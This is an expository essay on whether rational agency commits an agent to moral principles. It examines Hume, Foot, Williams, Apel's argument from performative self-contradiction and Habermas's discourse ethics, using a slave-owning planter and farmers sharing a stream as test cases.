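# Whether rational agency commits an agent to substantive moral principles

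## What the question asks

Moral philosophers disagree about whether reason alone can show a person that he ought to be moral. Some hold that anyone who argues, acts or makes choices has already accepted a moral principle, so a person who rejects morality contradicts himself. Others hold that someone could reason faultlessly and still reject every moral principle. The dispute goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, where Thrasymachus argues that justice is a tool the strong use to exploit the weak. Plato thought that a proper reply had to show that it is rational for people to be just "whoever they were and whatever their circumstances", as Bernard Williams put it in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

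A planter who owns slaves might argue well, succeed in his plans and have no false beliefs about the people he owns. He knows that they suffer, that they are as clever as he is and that they would rather be free, but he sees nothing wrong in slavery. If someone tried to enslave him, he would fight, but he would not say that the attacker had wronged him, so he claims nothing for himself that he denies to his slaves. Most people will call him wicked. It is much less clear that he has made a mistake of reasoning, the kind he could find by checking his own thoughts without learning anything new.

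### Three senses of "rational"

Whether he has made one depends on what "rational" means, and philosophers use the word in at least three ways.

"Rational" can mean coherent. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) lists some typical requirements of coherence. A person must not believe something and also its negation, intend two things they believe they cannot both do, or intend an end without intending what they believe it requires. Decision theory, the formal theory of preference, adds others. The paper proposes that a person's attitudes cohere when there is a logically possible world in which every belief is true, every intention succeeds and the person's state of mind is still as described. The planter's attitudes meet this test, because there is a logically possible world in which his accounts are right, his crop comes in and nobody escapes.

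Coherence has little to do with what a person's ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts an example from Stephen Darwall, in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, believes that this requires using a cleaver, and does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, and she could become coherent equally well by giving up the murder or by intending to use a cleaver.

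"Rational" can also mean good at reaching one's ends, which requires true beliefs about cause and effect. Someone who drinks seawater because he thinks it cures fever is coherent but not rational in this sense, since the seawater will make him sicker. Whether the planter is rational in this sense depends on what he wants and where he lives. If his slaves are likely to revolt, or his customers to boycott him, slaveholding may be a poor way to get rich, and he is making a mistake. But if the price of cotton rose, slaveholding could become a good way to get rich, which suggests that opponents of slavery have a different mistake in mind.

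Finally, a person may count as rational when he responds correctly to the reasons there are, meaning the considerations for and against what he might do. Philosophers disagree about whether this includes reasons he cannot know about. In an example of John Broome's, Lois's fish contains salmonella, which is a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is hardly irrational if she eats it without knowing. The planter, however, knows about his slaves' suffering. If it is a reason for him to free them, whatever he wants, then he is irrational in this sense because he ignores it. But this conclusion assumes that their suffering gives him a reason, which he would dispute and which does not follow from his being coherent or effective.

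Philosophers disagree about whether coherence and responsiveness to reasons are separate kinds of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome uses "rationality" only for coherence, Ralph Wedgwood thinks the two are ultimately the same, and Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord try to explain incoherence by showing that an incoherent person must have failed to respond to some reason. Even if Kiesewetter and Lord are right, it does not follow that a coherent person has responded to all his reasons. Anyone who argues from the planter's coherence to a conclusion about his neglect of other people's suffering therefore still has to justify that step.

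So the question has to start from a thin notion of a rational agent, as a being that acts for reasons, takes means to its ends and keeps its beliefs and intentions consistent. "Acts for reasons" means only that it acts on considerations, good or bad, that it takes to favour the act. The planter is a rational agent in this sense. If a philosopher builds more into the notion, such as a concern for others, the conclusion applies to fewer people, and probably not to the planter.

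### What he would have to accept

"No one may own another person" is a substantive moral principle because it concerns how agents treat others and rules out particular acts and ends, including the planter's. By contrast, "Treat like cases alike" only requires the planter to apply his standard evenly, whatever the standard is, so he can obey it and keep his slaves. He need only hold that anyone whose mother was a slave is a slave, and accept that he would have been one too if his mother had been.

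Suppose a philosopher offers to show that the planter must accept that no one may own another person. This is a claim about commitment, meaning that he must accept the principle to be consistent with what he already accepts or does. People often confuse it with three other claims: that the principle is true, that he has reason to obey it, and that it will come to motivate him.

A person can be committed to a claim that is false. A man who believes that all swans are white, and that there is a swan behind the barn, is committed to there being a white swan behind the barn, even if the swan is black. He can escape the commitment by dropping either belief, so philosophers who argue from commitments look for a starting point that nobody can drop. Williams notes that Aristotle and Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, begin by recommending a way of acting to anyone who has an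 interest in acting rationally or living well, rather than by trying to prove an ethical proposition true. On their approach, ethical propositions are justified by being what such a person would accept.

Having a reason to obey a moral demand is a further matter. Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell a person what to do given something he wants, from categorical ones, which hold whatever he wants. Moral demands look categorical: nobody withdraws "you should free them" on learning that the planter would rather not. But in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot pointed out that the same is true of etiquette. An invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person, and that "should" still applies to someone who thinks the rule is nonsense. Yet hardly anyone concludes that he has a reason to comply. Foot thought that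 defenders of morality had failed to say what makes the moral "should" different, and she judged the man who rejects morality guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency". On her account he need not be irrational either, since acting irrationally means defeating one's own purposes.

Foot later gave up this position, which *Volunteers and Conscripts* (Krishna 2020) assigns to her early career. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she blamed her earlier failures on "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action", meaning the assumption that reasons must rest on the agent's desires. Without that assumption, her argument that the immoral man need not be irrational is much weaker. The comparison with etiquette holds up better because it needs no theory of reasons. It shows only that a "should" can apply to someone regardless of what he wants and still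 leave open whether he has any reason to care.

### The amoralist

The remaining claim, about being moved, raises the case of the amoralist, a stock figure of moral philosophy who understands moral claims but is not moved by them. He need not share the planter's opinions, and might agree that slavery is wrong but keep his slaves anyway.

Internalists about moral judgment deny that an amoralist could exist, because they hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling at least some pull against doing it. They think the apparent amoralist either has not grasped what "wrong" means or is not sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who feigns remorse and says he knows what he did was wrong, because he wants a shorter sentence. Externalists think someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no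 pull against doing it. Most lay people seem to agree. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) reports a study by Shaun Nichols in which a majority of lay respondents thought that psychopaths can understand moral requirements while lacking the motivation to follow them.

Even if the internalists won this debate, they would have shown only that the unmoved man makes no real moral judgments, not that he reasons badly. Björklund and colleagues also warn against confusing internalism with moral rationalism, the view that a moral obligation always gives a person a reason to act.

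Williams gives the amoralist a more livable character than most accounts do. This amoralist may help a child out of passing sympathy, but he cannot easily use moral language while suspending judgment on every moral question. If he calls some acts all right and then cheerfully does one of them, others will assume he thinks it is all right. So he has to avoid moral talk, except perhaps to deceive. Williams thinks this is difficult but that one person might manage it, even though a whole community could not.

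Pointing to an obvious moral truth will not persuade the amoralist. G. E. Moore answered sceptics who doubted that there were any material objects by holding up his hand, since a hand is a material object. Williams thought there was no moral equivalent. It may be certain that a surgeon should not operate on a child without an anaesthetic, but this counts as an example of the ethical only to someone who already recognises the ethical. Williams concluded that philosophers should ask what to say about the amoralist, rather than what to say to him, since the people who listen to justifications of morality mostly accept it already. In *The amoralist*, a chapter of his *Morality* (1993), he also doubted that anyone could reason a person who cares about nothing into caring about something. A sound argument might therefore show that the planter is inconsistent without leading him to free any of his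 slaves. That would be disappointing, but it would not be an objection to the argument as a proof of commitment.

### The shape of the arguments

If examples will not do, the alternative is to start from something that the amoralist himself cannot help doing. Williams calls this an Archimedean point, after Archimedes' boast that he could move the earth if he had somewhere to stand. The argument then runs:

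1. You cannot avoid doing X.
2. Doing X involves accepting P.
3. So you must accept P.

Most philosophers who try to derive morality from rational agency offer some version of this argument, with arguing, acting or willing in place of X. Such an argument can fail in its reach, its content or its authority, and a deliberately bad example shows all three problems. Anyone who plays chess accepts that bishops move diagonally. The argument lacks reach because nobody has to play chess, so its starting point is true of only some rational agents. It fails on content because a rule about bishops is not a moral principle. It has little authority because a player with good reason to abandon the game may have no reason left to follow its rules. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) contrasts the norms of a game, which have force only for people with good enough reason to take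 part, with those of rationality and morality, which bind agents whatever their motives.

Replacing chess with a less optional activity improves the reach, but "cannot avoid" is ambiguous. Nobody can avoid arguing while he argues, which is much weaker than being unable to avoid arguing at all. The principle may also have too little content. Perhaps every agent must accept that something is worth doing by its own standards. That may well be true, but it does not help the slaves. A philosopher can get more content by starting from something richer, such as honest debate among equals, but then the planter may simply stay away. Foot's question about etiquette also remains a problem for authority even where the activity is inescapable, because being unable to stop doing something does not obviously give anyone a reason to do it by the rules.

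### Hume, Kant and the present positions

The debate rests on a disagreement about whether reason can set ends. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argues that it cannot. On his view, reason works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts; without some such desire, knowing the total would not move him to act. Hume infers that since reason cannot start an action, it cannot stop one either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion. He adds that a man's anger represents the world no more than his height does, so it cannot be false and therefore cannot contradict reason. On this account, people call a passion unreasonable only when it comes with a false judgment, either that something exists or that some means will work.

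Hume therefore says that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason. In the next, less famous sentence, he says the same of choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. So his argument does not support selfishness, and he counted benevolence among the "calm passions" that people mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance. If Hume is right, the planter lacks a feeling, and no proof could replace it.

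Hume's modern followers usually keep one rule of practical reason, that a person should take the means to his ends. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) point out that this rule, too, is supposed to bind people whether or not they care to follow it. Anyone who rejects moral requirements because no standards of that kind can exist should explain why this rule is an exception. Wallace and Kiesewetter suggest that Hume himself may have been sceptical about all practical reason. This is a real difficulty for his followers, but it does not show that any moral standard binds the planter. Kant, by contrast, held that reason sets ends and requires some actions whatever anyone wants. Both camps mostly agree that beliefs and intentions ought to cohere, but they differ over how much more reason requires.

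Among those who think morality follows from rational agency, Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas start from argument, Alan Gewirth from purposive action, and Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, from willing. Korsgaard and David Velleman are also the best-known constitutivists. Enoch (2011), a leading critic of constitutivism, describes it in *Shmagency revisited* as a family of views that try to ground norms in what is constitutive of action and agency. Michael Smith holds that people have reason to do what they would want to do if they were fully rational, and he expects fully rational people to want the same things. David Gauthier fits this group only loosely, because he argues that accepting moral limits on the pursuit of self-interest benefits the agent. Henry Sidgwick thought prudence and impartial morality were both rational and feared that they often conflict. Hume and Williams, and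 Foot in 1972, deny that rational agency as such commits anyone to morality. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon believe in truths about what people have reason to do that do not depend on what anyone wants. On their view, a planter could be fully consistent and still miss a reason he has.

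## Apel's argument that anyone who argues has accepted moral norms

Suppose someone gives the planter an argument that slavery is wrong. He can ask for a proof of its premises, and then for a proof of whatever those rest on. The German philosopher Hans Albert, a follower of Karl Popper, thought that questions like these defeat every attempt to justify a claim once and for all. Anyone who makes the attempt ends in one of three ways:

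- He gives a reason for each reason and never finishes (an infinite regress).
- He relies at some point on a claim he was supposed to be justifying (a circle).
- He stops at a claim that he declares certain and does not justify (a dogma).

Albert named this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who said he had pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Many philosophers had chosen to stop justifying their beliefs when they reached truths they took to be self-evident. Albert answered that people can doubt any such truth, so any stopping point is arbitrary. He proposed that philosophers give up looking for foundations and expose all their beliefs, including moral ones, to constant criticism. But he agreed with Popper that adopting this critical attitude is itself a moral decision, which no argument can finally justify.

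If nobody can justify the decision to listen to criticism, the planter makes no mistake by deciding against it. Karl-Otto Apel thought that Albert had overlooked a way of justifying claims. In *El problema de la fundamentación filosófica última desde una pragmática trascendental*, the Spanish translation of his German reply to Albert, Apel (1976) argued that the trilemma arises only if one assumes that justifying a claim means deducing it from other claims. Logicians can safely study deductions without asking who makes them. Apel thought that ignoring the person was a fallacy here, because a person raises the doubt, and one can ask what he has to accept in order to raise it.

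### What a critic cannot criticise

Apel borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a person who tried to doubt everything could not doubt anything. A meteorologist who questions a forecast, for example, takes for granted that the earth rotates. Apel conceded that scientists may later overturn any particular certainty of this kind, but he thought that they could not overturn the rules of criticism. Even W. W. Bartley, who wanted to expose every belief to criticism, came to admit that logic had to be an exception, since nobody can hold a critical discussion without it.

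Apel also had a quicker but weaker argument. He said that if the principle that every claim is fallible is itself fallible, then it is not fallible, which produces a paradox like the liar's. But a claim that might be false can still be true. Albert could consistently say that everyone is fallible and that he may be wrong about this too.

To pick out the claims that no critic can do without, Apel proposed a test. He counted a claim as finally grounded if it meets two conditions:

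1. Nobody can deny it without a performative self-contradiction, which is a clash between what a speaker asserts and what the act of asserting it presupposes.
2. Nobody can deduce it from other claims without begging the question, because the deduction would already rely on it.

Albert would say that such a claim leads straight into the circle. Apel thought it showed that the search for reasons had reached something every argument depends on. In *Performative Inkonsistenz für Fallibilisten*, Rähme considers the second condition redundant, because Apel's position implies that any claim meeting the first also meets the second.

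Philosophers call this method retorsion, from the Latin for turning back, because it turns the sceptic's act of doubting against his doubt. Aristotle used it to defend the principle of non-contradiction. He thought that nobody could prove the principle but that he could refute any opponent who was willing to say something, and he compared an opponent who would say nothing to a plant.

Popper thought that a person could be an irrationalist without contradicting himself, by refusing to accept arguments. Apel replied that anyone who defends irrationalism is already arguing. He thought that someone who really gave up reasons would lose the ability to understand his own conduct, as happens in some mental illness or in suicidal despair. That may be true of a person who gives up argument altogether, but a planter who argues about the price of cotton can refuse to discuss slavery and still understand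 his own conduct.

### Two test cases

The clearest performative self-contradiction is "I do not exist". A speaker cannot say this truly, because he has to exist to say anything. The claim itself is consistent, since he might never have been born, and after his death other people can truly say that he does not exist.

Apel took this analysis from Jaakko Hintikka, who had used it to explain Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", a case that meets both of Apel's conditions. On Hintikka's reading, Descartes is certain that he exists because he notices that trying to deny it defeats itself. He seems to deduce his existence from his thinking, but that deduction works only for real thinkers, since Hamlet thinks and does not exist. Descartes would therefore have to assume that he is a real thinker.

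Kettner (2017), in *Argumentative Discourse*, applies the method to a claim about conduct, namely that everyone may assert whatever serves his interests. A lobbyist might say this and want his listeners to accept it as true. If he is right, Kettner argues, everyone may assert or deny anything, and it no longer makes sense to try to convince others that a belief is correct and its negation incorrect. So the listeners cannot take the lobbyist to be trying to convince them that his claim is true, although he appears to be doing so.

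This is much weaker than the case of existence, because a man has to exist in order to speak, but he can still tell the truth when he is allowed to lie. The lobbyist may be telling it now. His listeners have less reason to trust him, but they can examine his argument, just as they could check a proof by a mathematician who often lies. Kettner gives a better example: a person who says that argument is nothing but a power game. If he is asked why anyone should believe this, any reason he gives is, on his own account, only another move in the game.

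Kettner says that someone who persists in such a contradiction drops out of the argument, because the others can no longer treat him as a judge of reasons. He admits that a person might be willing to accept this loss, but replies that such a person could not have a good reason for thinking it acceptable. This reply will worry only someone who still cares about good reasons.

### What arguers have to accept

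Kettner looks for moral norms among the presuppositions of discourse, Apel's word for argument in which people test disputed claims by reasons alone. He takes the aim of discourse to be a consensus that depends on how good the reasons are. To test whether a rule is a presupposition, he imagines people arguing without it and asks whether they could still see themselves as pursuing that aim. The table gives the main results, and its last column shows whether each rule tells agents how to treat one another.

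| Presupposition | What goes wrong without it | Moral? |
|---|---|---|
| The arguers exist and can follow language and reasons | There is nobody to make or test a claim | No |
| They avoid open contradictions | No reason ever counts against another | No |
| They treat each other as equals in judging reasons | Anyone can end a dispute by discounting whoever raised it | Yes |
| They keep every conclusion open to new objections | Someone has to protect a conclusion from criticism, and his reason for doing so is open to criticism too | No, or only indirectly |
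| They keep the discussion open to all persons | Some outside authority, and not the arguers' own insight, shapes the result | Yes |
| They share responsibility for keeping it open | Openness depends on luck | Yes |

Apel and Kettner both find the moral content of the rules of argument in equal recognition and shared responsibility. Habermas defends a weaker version of the argument. In *Da semântica formal à pragmática transcendental* (2020), he denies that even these rules are moral, because someone who breaks them while discussing the facts spoils the inquiry without wronging anyone.

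Most of the argument's moral content comes from the rule about equals, so it matters whether someone who denies that rule contradicts himself. Suppose the planter is arguing with one of his slaves and says, "Your objections don't count, because you are a slave." Kettner's test shows what is wrong with this. An arguer who may discount people can dismiss any disagreement, so the planter is only pretending to test his opinion and is no longer finding out which reasons are better.

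He can easily get around this, though, by weighing the slave's objections exactly as he would weigh a neighbour's, answering them as well as he can, and still thinking that slaves are entitled to nothing more than a fair reply. Under Kettner's test, he may not ignore an argument because of who gave it. That makes people equal as judges of reasons, but whether this equality has any force once the argument is over is a separate question. Kettner himself calls the resulting morality too thin to rank with common-sense morality.

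The planter might also discuss slavery only with other planters. Kettner's requirement of openness rules this out. He allows experts to confine a discussion to experts, but only for reasons that they could offer to the people they exclude and that those people could accept. Yet the requirement is close to being true by definition, because Kettner defines argumentative discourse as a practice "open to all persons" who can judge reasons. Planters who debate only among themselves are engaged in a different practice, and they do not contradict its presuppositions. Their debate may still be a serious attempt to find something out, such as whether a new plough is worth the money.

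Kettner replies that anyone who disputes his account of the aim of discourse must pursue that same aim in arguing if he wants others to take him seriously. But the critic only has to offer reasons to the people he wants to persuade, who need not include everyone. He can also want them to see the truth without caring whether they all agree.

### The ideal communication community

Apel's own argument for including everyone starts from what it means to claim that something is true. Someone who says that the earth is round thinks that anyone, not just the people in the room, could check the claim and would have reason to accept it. Apel thought that this holds even for private thought. To be sure of his own existence, the last human being on earth would have to suppose that a real community of speakers had once existed, and that an unlimited, ideal community could confirm what he thinks.

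Apel's ideal communication community consists of all possible arguers, following the rules of argument perfectly. He developed the idea from Charles Sanders Peirce, who had tied truth to the agreement of an unlimited community of inquirers. Real discussions always fall short of the ideal, but Apel thought every arguer has to anticipate it. He hoped to base an ethics on the tension between real discussion and the ideal.

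Someone who claims to know a truth plausibly expects everyone to agree, but it is less plausible that he thereby owes everyone something. A mathematician who proves a theorem can believe that it holds for all people without replying to everyone who writes to her about it. She should not reject a sound objection because of who sent it, but this is again a rule about how to treat objections, not about what she owes the people who raise them.

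The norm Apel finally proposed has much more content. It requires the community of arguers to take up every human need that people can reconcile, by argument, with everyone else's. This would trouble the planter, since his slaves need to be free and he would have to show why his own needs stand in the way. However, Kettner, in *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, points out that Apel relied on a substantive moral assumption to reach the norm, that "one should not unnecessarily sacrifice a finite, individual human interest". The planter can deny this assumption while arguing, because denying it does not presuppose it in the way that speaking presupposes that he exists.

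### Why failing to assert something does not make it false

In an essay in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr 1990), Apel says that the basic form of his ethics can be grounded "in an undisputably valid manner". Boris Rähme defended this kind of final justification in his early work but later gave it up. In *Ambition, Modesty, and Performative Inconsistency*, he tries to save what he can of the argument by stating it precisely.

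He begins by considering attempts to assert something. The presuppositions of such an attempt are all the statements that follow, by logic and the meanings of words alone, from the fact that this speaker asserts this. If what the speaker says contradicts one of them, the attempt fails, and the speaker has uttered a sentence without asserting anything.

Some attempts fail only for particular speakers. Anna cannot assert "I never claim that anything is true", because asserting something involves claiming that it is true. But Ben can assert the same thing about Anna. Rähme calls this inconsistency local. No speaker can assert "Nobody ever claims that anything is true", and he calls this inconsistency global. "I do not exist" is a local case, since other people can say it of the speaker. Apel therefore needs something stronger than his model example. If the planter could not deny a moral norm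 but his neighbour could deny it for him, the norm would be no more secure than any other disputed claim.

A failed assertion may also have true content. In his German paper, Rähme considers sentences of the kind G. E. Moore made famous, such as "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining". Something is badly wrong with saying this, but it is true of anyone who has not noticed the rain. So Apel cannot simply infer that a statement is false from a failed attempt to assert it.

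### Stroud's objection

In 1968, Barry Stroud raised a more general form of this problem against transcendental arguments, which try to show that something must hold because something undeniable would be impossible without it. Schüz explains the objection in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*: whenever a philosopher says that some fact makes a thing possible, a critic can reply that belief in that fact, rather than the fact itself, makes the thing possible.

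For example, a traveller deciding between Paris and Rome has to believe that she can get to either. She can decide even if the airport in Rome has just closed, because deciding requires only the belief. Similarly, arguers may have to believe that they ought to treat each other as equals, but they may argue just as well even if they have no such obligation.

This is less damaging than it looks to the question of what the planter is committed to, because a commitment can be false. If all arguers had to believe in their equality, a planter who denied it would be inconsistent whether or not the belief was true. Many philosophers have therefore settled for modest transcendental arguments, which conclude only that people cannot avoid some belief. But a planter who learns that he holds a belief only because he cannot argue without it has learned nothing in its favour. He may come to think of it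 as a convenient fiction, like the assumption that every member of a debating club is honourable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* leaves open whether modest arguments are still useful against sceptics.

Kettner thinks there is no gap between belief and truth in this special case. On his view, which he calls discursive constructivism, a claim's validity is only what people construct when they reason together under the right conditions. A group can still be wrong about ordinary facts, because further argument may overturn what it accepts. But no argument could overturn a norm that people have to acknowledge even to doubt it. Kettner concludes that there is no real difference between such a norm's being valid for arguers and its being valid.

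A drawback of Apel's argument is that it makes the validity of moral norms depend on reasoners. Stern, in *Silencing the Sceptic?*, suggests that this may be easier to accept in ethics than in the theory of knowledge, because saying that moral norms depend on minds is less radical than saying that the physical world does. Moral realists, who think that slavery would be wrong whatever reasoners constructed, would still reject this dependence.

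More seriously, the planter can also reject the claim that people construct validity together. Many philosophers have rejected it, and he can do so without contradicting himself as he would if he denied his own existence. Apel promised an argument that rests only on what nobody can deny, but Kettner's version also needs a disputed theory of validity.

### Rähme's added premise

Rähme leaves the nature of truth alone and adds a premise about morality, that a moral statement can be true only if it is possible to assert it. If the norm is that arguers ought to treat each other as equals, his argument runs:

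1. Any attempt to assert that arguers need not treat each other as equals is performatively inconsistent, whoever makes it.
2. If every attempt to assert something is performatively inconsistent, nobody can assert it.
3. So nobody can assert that arguers need not treat each other as equals.
4. If it were true that arguers need not treat each other as equals, someone could assert it.
5. So it is not true that they need not.
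6. So arguers ought to treat each other as equals.

Step 4 applies the added premise. Rähme does not accept it for statements in general, and counterexamples are easy to find. For instance, before there were any people, it was true that nobody was asserting anything, but nobody could have asserted it then. He does defend the premise for moral statements, though he says only that it is not wildly implausible. His reason is that moral statements are meant to guide and assess conduct, and a statement that nobody can assert seems badly suited to that.

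This defence works better for statements that assert moral requirements than for statements that deny them. Step 4 is about the statement that arguers need *not* treat each other as equals. Someone who thinks there are no moral requirements at all does not offer this statement as guidance, so it could be useless as guidance and still be true. Rähme can accept this, because he assumes from the outset that some moral statements are true and admits that his version is useless for refuting a moral sceptic, the person Apel wanted to answer.

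Step 1 is even harder to defend. By Rähme's definition, denying a norm is globally inconsistent only if the norm follows, by logic and meaning alone, from the mere fact that someone asserts something. Since people do assert things, any norm that passed this test would be true, and the argument would not need the premise about assertability. Rähme gives a second version of the argument that omits this premise.

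It is hard to think of a moral norm that follows merely from the fact that someone asserts something. Suppose an overseer tells a slave that the river is rising. Nothing seems to follow about how the overseer ought to treat him, except perhaps that he ought not to say this if he knows it is false. Even that may be a rule of assertion rather than a moral norm, just as moving bishops diagonally is a rule of chess. Rähme says it would be surprising if the moral value of humanity followed from the fact that someone asserts something. He is unsure whether any moral statement follows from it, and thinks the answer depends on which theory of assertion is correct.

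Apel's defenders could loosen the definition so that an attempt fails whenever the speaker contradicts something he is committed to accepting. The argument would then depend on the premise about assertability. But they would have to show that anyone who asserts something commits himself to treating others as equals, and the overseer does not appear to have made that commitment. Kettner finds such a commitment because he starts from open discussion among people who want to agree for good reasons, which already requires them to take each other seriously. The planter can easily avoid that kind of discussion, even though he has to assert things every day.

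## Habermas's derivation of a moral principle from the rules of argument

Jürgen Habermas agreed with his Frankfurt colleague Apel that nobody can argue without accepting certain rules. But he came to think that these rules were not moral and that no moral norm followed directly from them. So he added a second premise, about what it means to justify a norm, and argued that the rules and this premise together lead to a moral principle. If neither premise is moral, he is not assuming what he wants to prove, and even a moral sceptic should be able to accept both.

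Habermas published the argument in 1983 and kept changing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes his moral theory as an evolving programme, spread over a series of essays, that never received a settled statement. He died in March 2026.

### Convincing people and making them comply

Suppose a farmer says to her neighbour, "Please close your sluice on Tuesdays, because my beans are dying." On Habermas's account, in saying this she claims that her words make sense, that the beans are dying, that she means what she says, and that it is right for her to ask. He calls these validity claims. Her neighbour can challenge any of them, and she then owes him a reason. Velasco (2020), in *O debate Habermas versus Apel sobre a ética do discurso*, notes that Apel held that no speaker can disown any of the four, since someone who says "this is true, but I am lying" undoes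 her own assertion.

If the farmer relies on her neighbour to see that her reasons are good, Habermas calls this communicative action. If she uses whatever gets the sluice closed, such as a threat or a story about an inspector, she is acting strategically. Epoché Magazine (2023) gives the example of an authoritarian government that gets its subjects to follow its norms by threatening them with violence, without trying to convince them of anything.

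People can act strategically without threatening or deceiving one another. In his essay in the collection by Benhabib and Dallmayr, Apel imagines mafia groups who agree on how to run the drugs trade undisturbed. He points out that bargainers often do best by agreeing at the expense of someone outside the negotiation. Two farmers at the top of the valley could divide the stream to their own satisfaction and leave nothing for the third. Habermas therefore has to base morality on the kind of agreement that people reach because reasons have convinced them. He thinks they aim at this kind of agreement whenever they stop to argue about a disputed claim.

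### Alexy's rules and the two principles

Habermas took his main rules of argument from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. They come on top of the rules of logic and the requirement that speakers be sincere and give reasons when asked:

1. Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express his attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from using these rights.

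Habermas offered these rules of argument as a sample and never gave a full list. He found such rules by looking for performative self-contradictions. For example, a farmer who says "We showed that the division was fair by keeping the people downstream out of the room" seems to contradict the claim to have shown it.

From such rules Habermas hoped to reach a principle of universalization, which he called (U). He also stated a discourse principle, (D). He worded both differently in the 1990s than he had in 1983:

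| | 1983 | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| (D) | A norm can claim to be valid only if it meets, or could meet, with everyone's approval as participants in a practical discourse (an argument about what to do). | A norm of action, moral or not, is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as participants in a rational discourse. |
| (U) | A norm is valid only if everyone it affects can accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance is likely to have for everyone's interests, and these are preferred to the consequences of the known alternatives. | A norm is valid if and only if all concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance for each individual's interests and values. |

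(D) specifies who has to be able to agree, but not what they should consider. (U) adds that they should consider what would happen to each person if everyone followed the norm. (D) is also compatible with there being no valid moral norms. Habermas says it gives a condition that norms would meet if someone could justify them, and leaves open whether anyone can.

(U) is a test for norms rather than a command, but it has substantive content. Unlike "Treat like cases alike", it rules out any norm that permits slavery, because the slaves could not freely accept the norm's effects on them. If the planter is committed to (U), he has to give up his slaves or admit that he cannot justify keeping them.

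### The derivation

With its middle steps filled in from Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, the argument runs:

1. Everyone who argues has to suppose that the discussion follows the rules above, so that only the better reasons decide its outcome.
2. Everyone who discusses whether to adopt a norm of action knows what it means to justify one.
3. Under the rules, everyone whom the norm affects can say what it would do to his interests, and nobody may trick or force him into agreeing.
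4. So only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can influence the outcome.
5. So anyone who seriously tries to justify a norm has implicitly accepted (U).

Five farms share a stream that shrinks every August. By custom, the farmer furthest upstream takes as much water as he likes, and in dry years the lowest farm gets none. The farmer there challenges the custom. The others must let her speak and may not threaten her. She says that she cannot accept a norm under which she loses her crop whenever it fails to rain. Someone then proposes that each farm open its sluice for the same number of hours a week. The orchard at the top would bear less fruit, but both it and the beans at the bottom would survive. If all five farmers can accept this, knowing how it will affect each of them, the new norm passes (U) and the old one fails.

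Alexy's rules do not require this way of settling the matter, though it is attractive. They entitle the downstream farmer to say what she needs, but they do not specify how much weight others should give her need. Suppose the upstream farmer hears her out, believes her and answers every objection she makes, but still thinks that the water belongs to his family because his grandfather dug the channel, and that nobody's need gives them a claim to what is his. He has not broken any of the rules. The two have failed to agree, and the rules do not settle which of them is right.

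The argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4, and only the premise about justification could close it. But that premise is vague. If justifying a norm means giving good reasons for it, the upstream farmer can accept the premise and say that he has given some. If it means giving reasons that everyone could accept given how the norm affects them, his custom is unjustified. But then the premise is very close to (U), and he has no more reason to accept it than he had to accept (U). Someone who thinks that God's will or ancient title settles who owns the water would also reject the premise on this second reading, without being confused about what "justify" means.

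The upstream farmer also has a say under (U). He does best under the old custom, so he may well not prefer equal hours, the preference that the 1983 wording seems to require. If his refusal counts, no division of a scarce resource will be valid. Habermas avoids this result by distinguishing agreement in discourse from a contract. People make a contract because each expects to gain from it, whereas in discourse they accept a norm because they see that the reasons for it are good, whoever gains.

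To make the derivation work, Habermas holds that reasons lose their "agent-relative meaning" when people bring them into a discourse. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, as the loss of my crop is a reason for me, while an agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone, as the loss of somebody's crop might be. If the downstream farmer's loss is a reason for everyone in the valley, the upstream farmer has to weigh it against his own, and something like (U) follows quite easily. But listening to her commits him at most to understanding why she wants the water and admitting that she is right to want it. He can do both without thinking that he has any reason to let her have it.

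### Whether the farmers have to decide together

Habermas regarded (U) as an improvement on Kant's categorical imperative, which tells a person to act only on principles that he could will as universal laws. A person can apply Kant's test alone, but Habermas thought that this worked for Kant only because Kant assumed that people are similar enough for each to imagine himself in everyone else's place. He thought that people with different ways of life need to ask each other. The upstream farmer may not know that his neighbour's beans feed her family, or that she thinks it wrong to dam a river at all. The later wording of (U) mentions values as well as interests so that the others cannot ignore objections like hers to damming rivers.

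Real discussion clearly helps people find out what a norm would do, but it is less clear that the norm's validity depends on discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher McMahon finds two ideas in (U). On the first, each farmer judges independently whether the norm would satisfy everyone's interests, and their judgments happen to coincide. A well-informed person could do this alone, so the contrast with Kant mostly disappears. On the second, which McMahon thinks Habermas intends, the farmers make a single joint judgment. But then each has to wait for the others before deciding, and none has a basis for his own view. McMahon adds that anyone who broke the norm would end the agreement that made it valid, so nobody could say that the violator had done wrong.

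This last point seems hasty, since (U) concerns what people *could* accept, and a farmer who steals water at night could still accept the norm against it. The rest of the objection is harder to answer. Habermas himself has to let people imagine the views of those who are absent, because a norm usually affects far more people than can take part in a discussion.

### The critics and Habermas's reply

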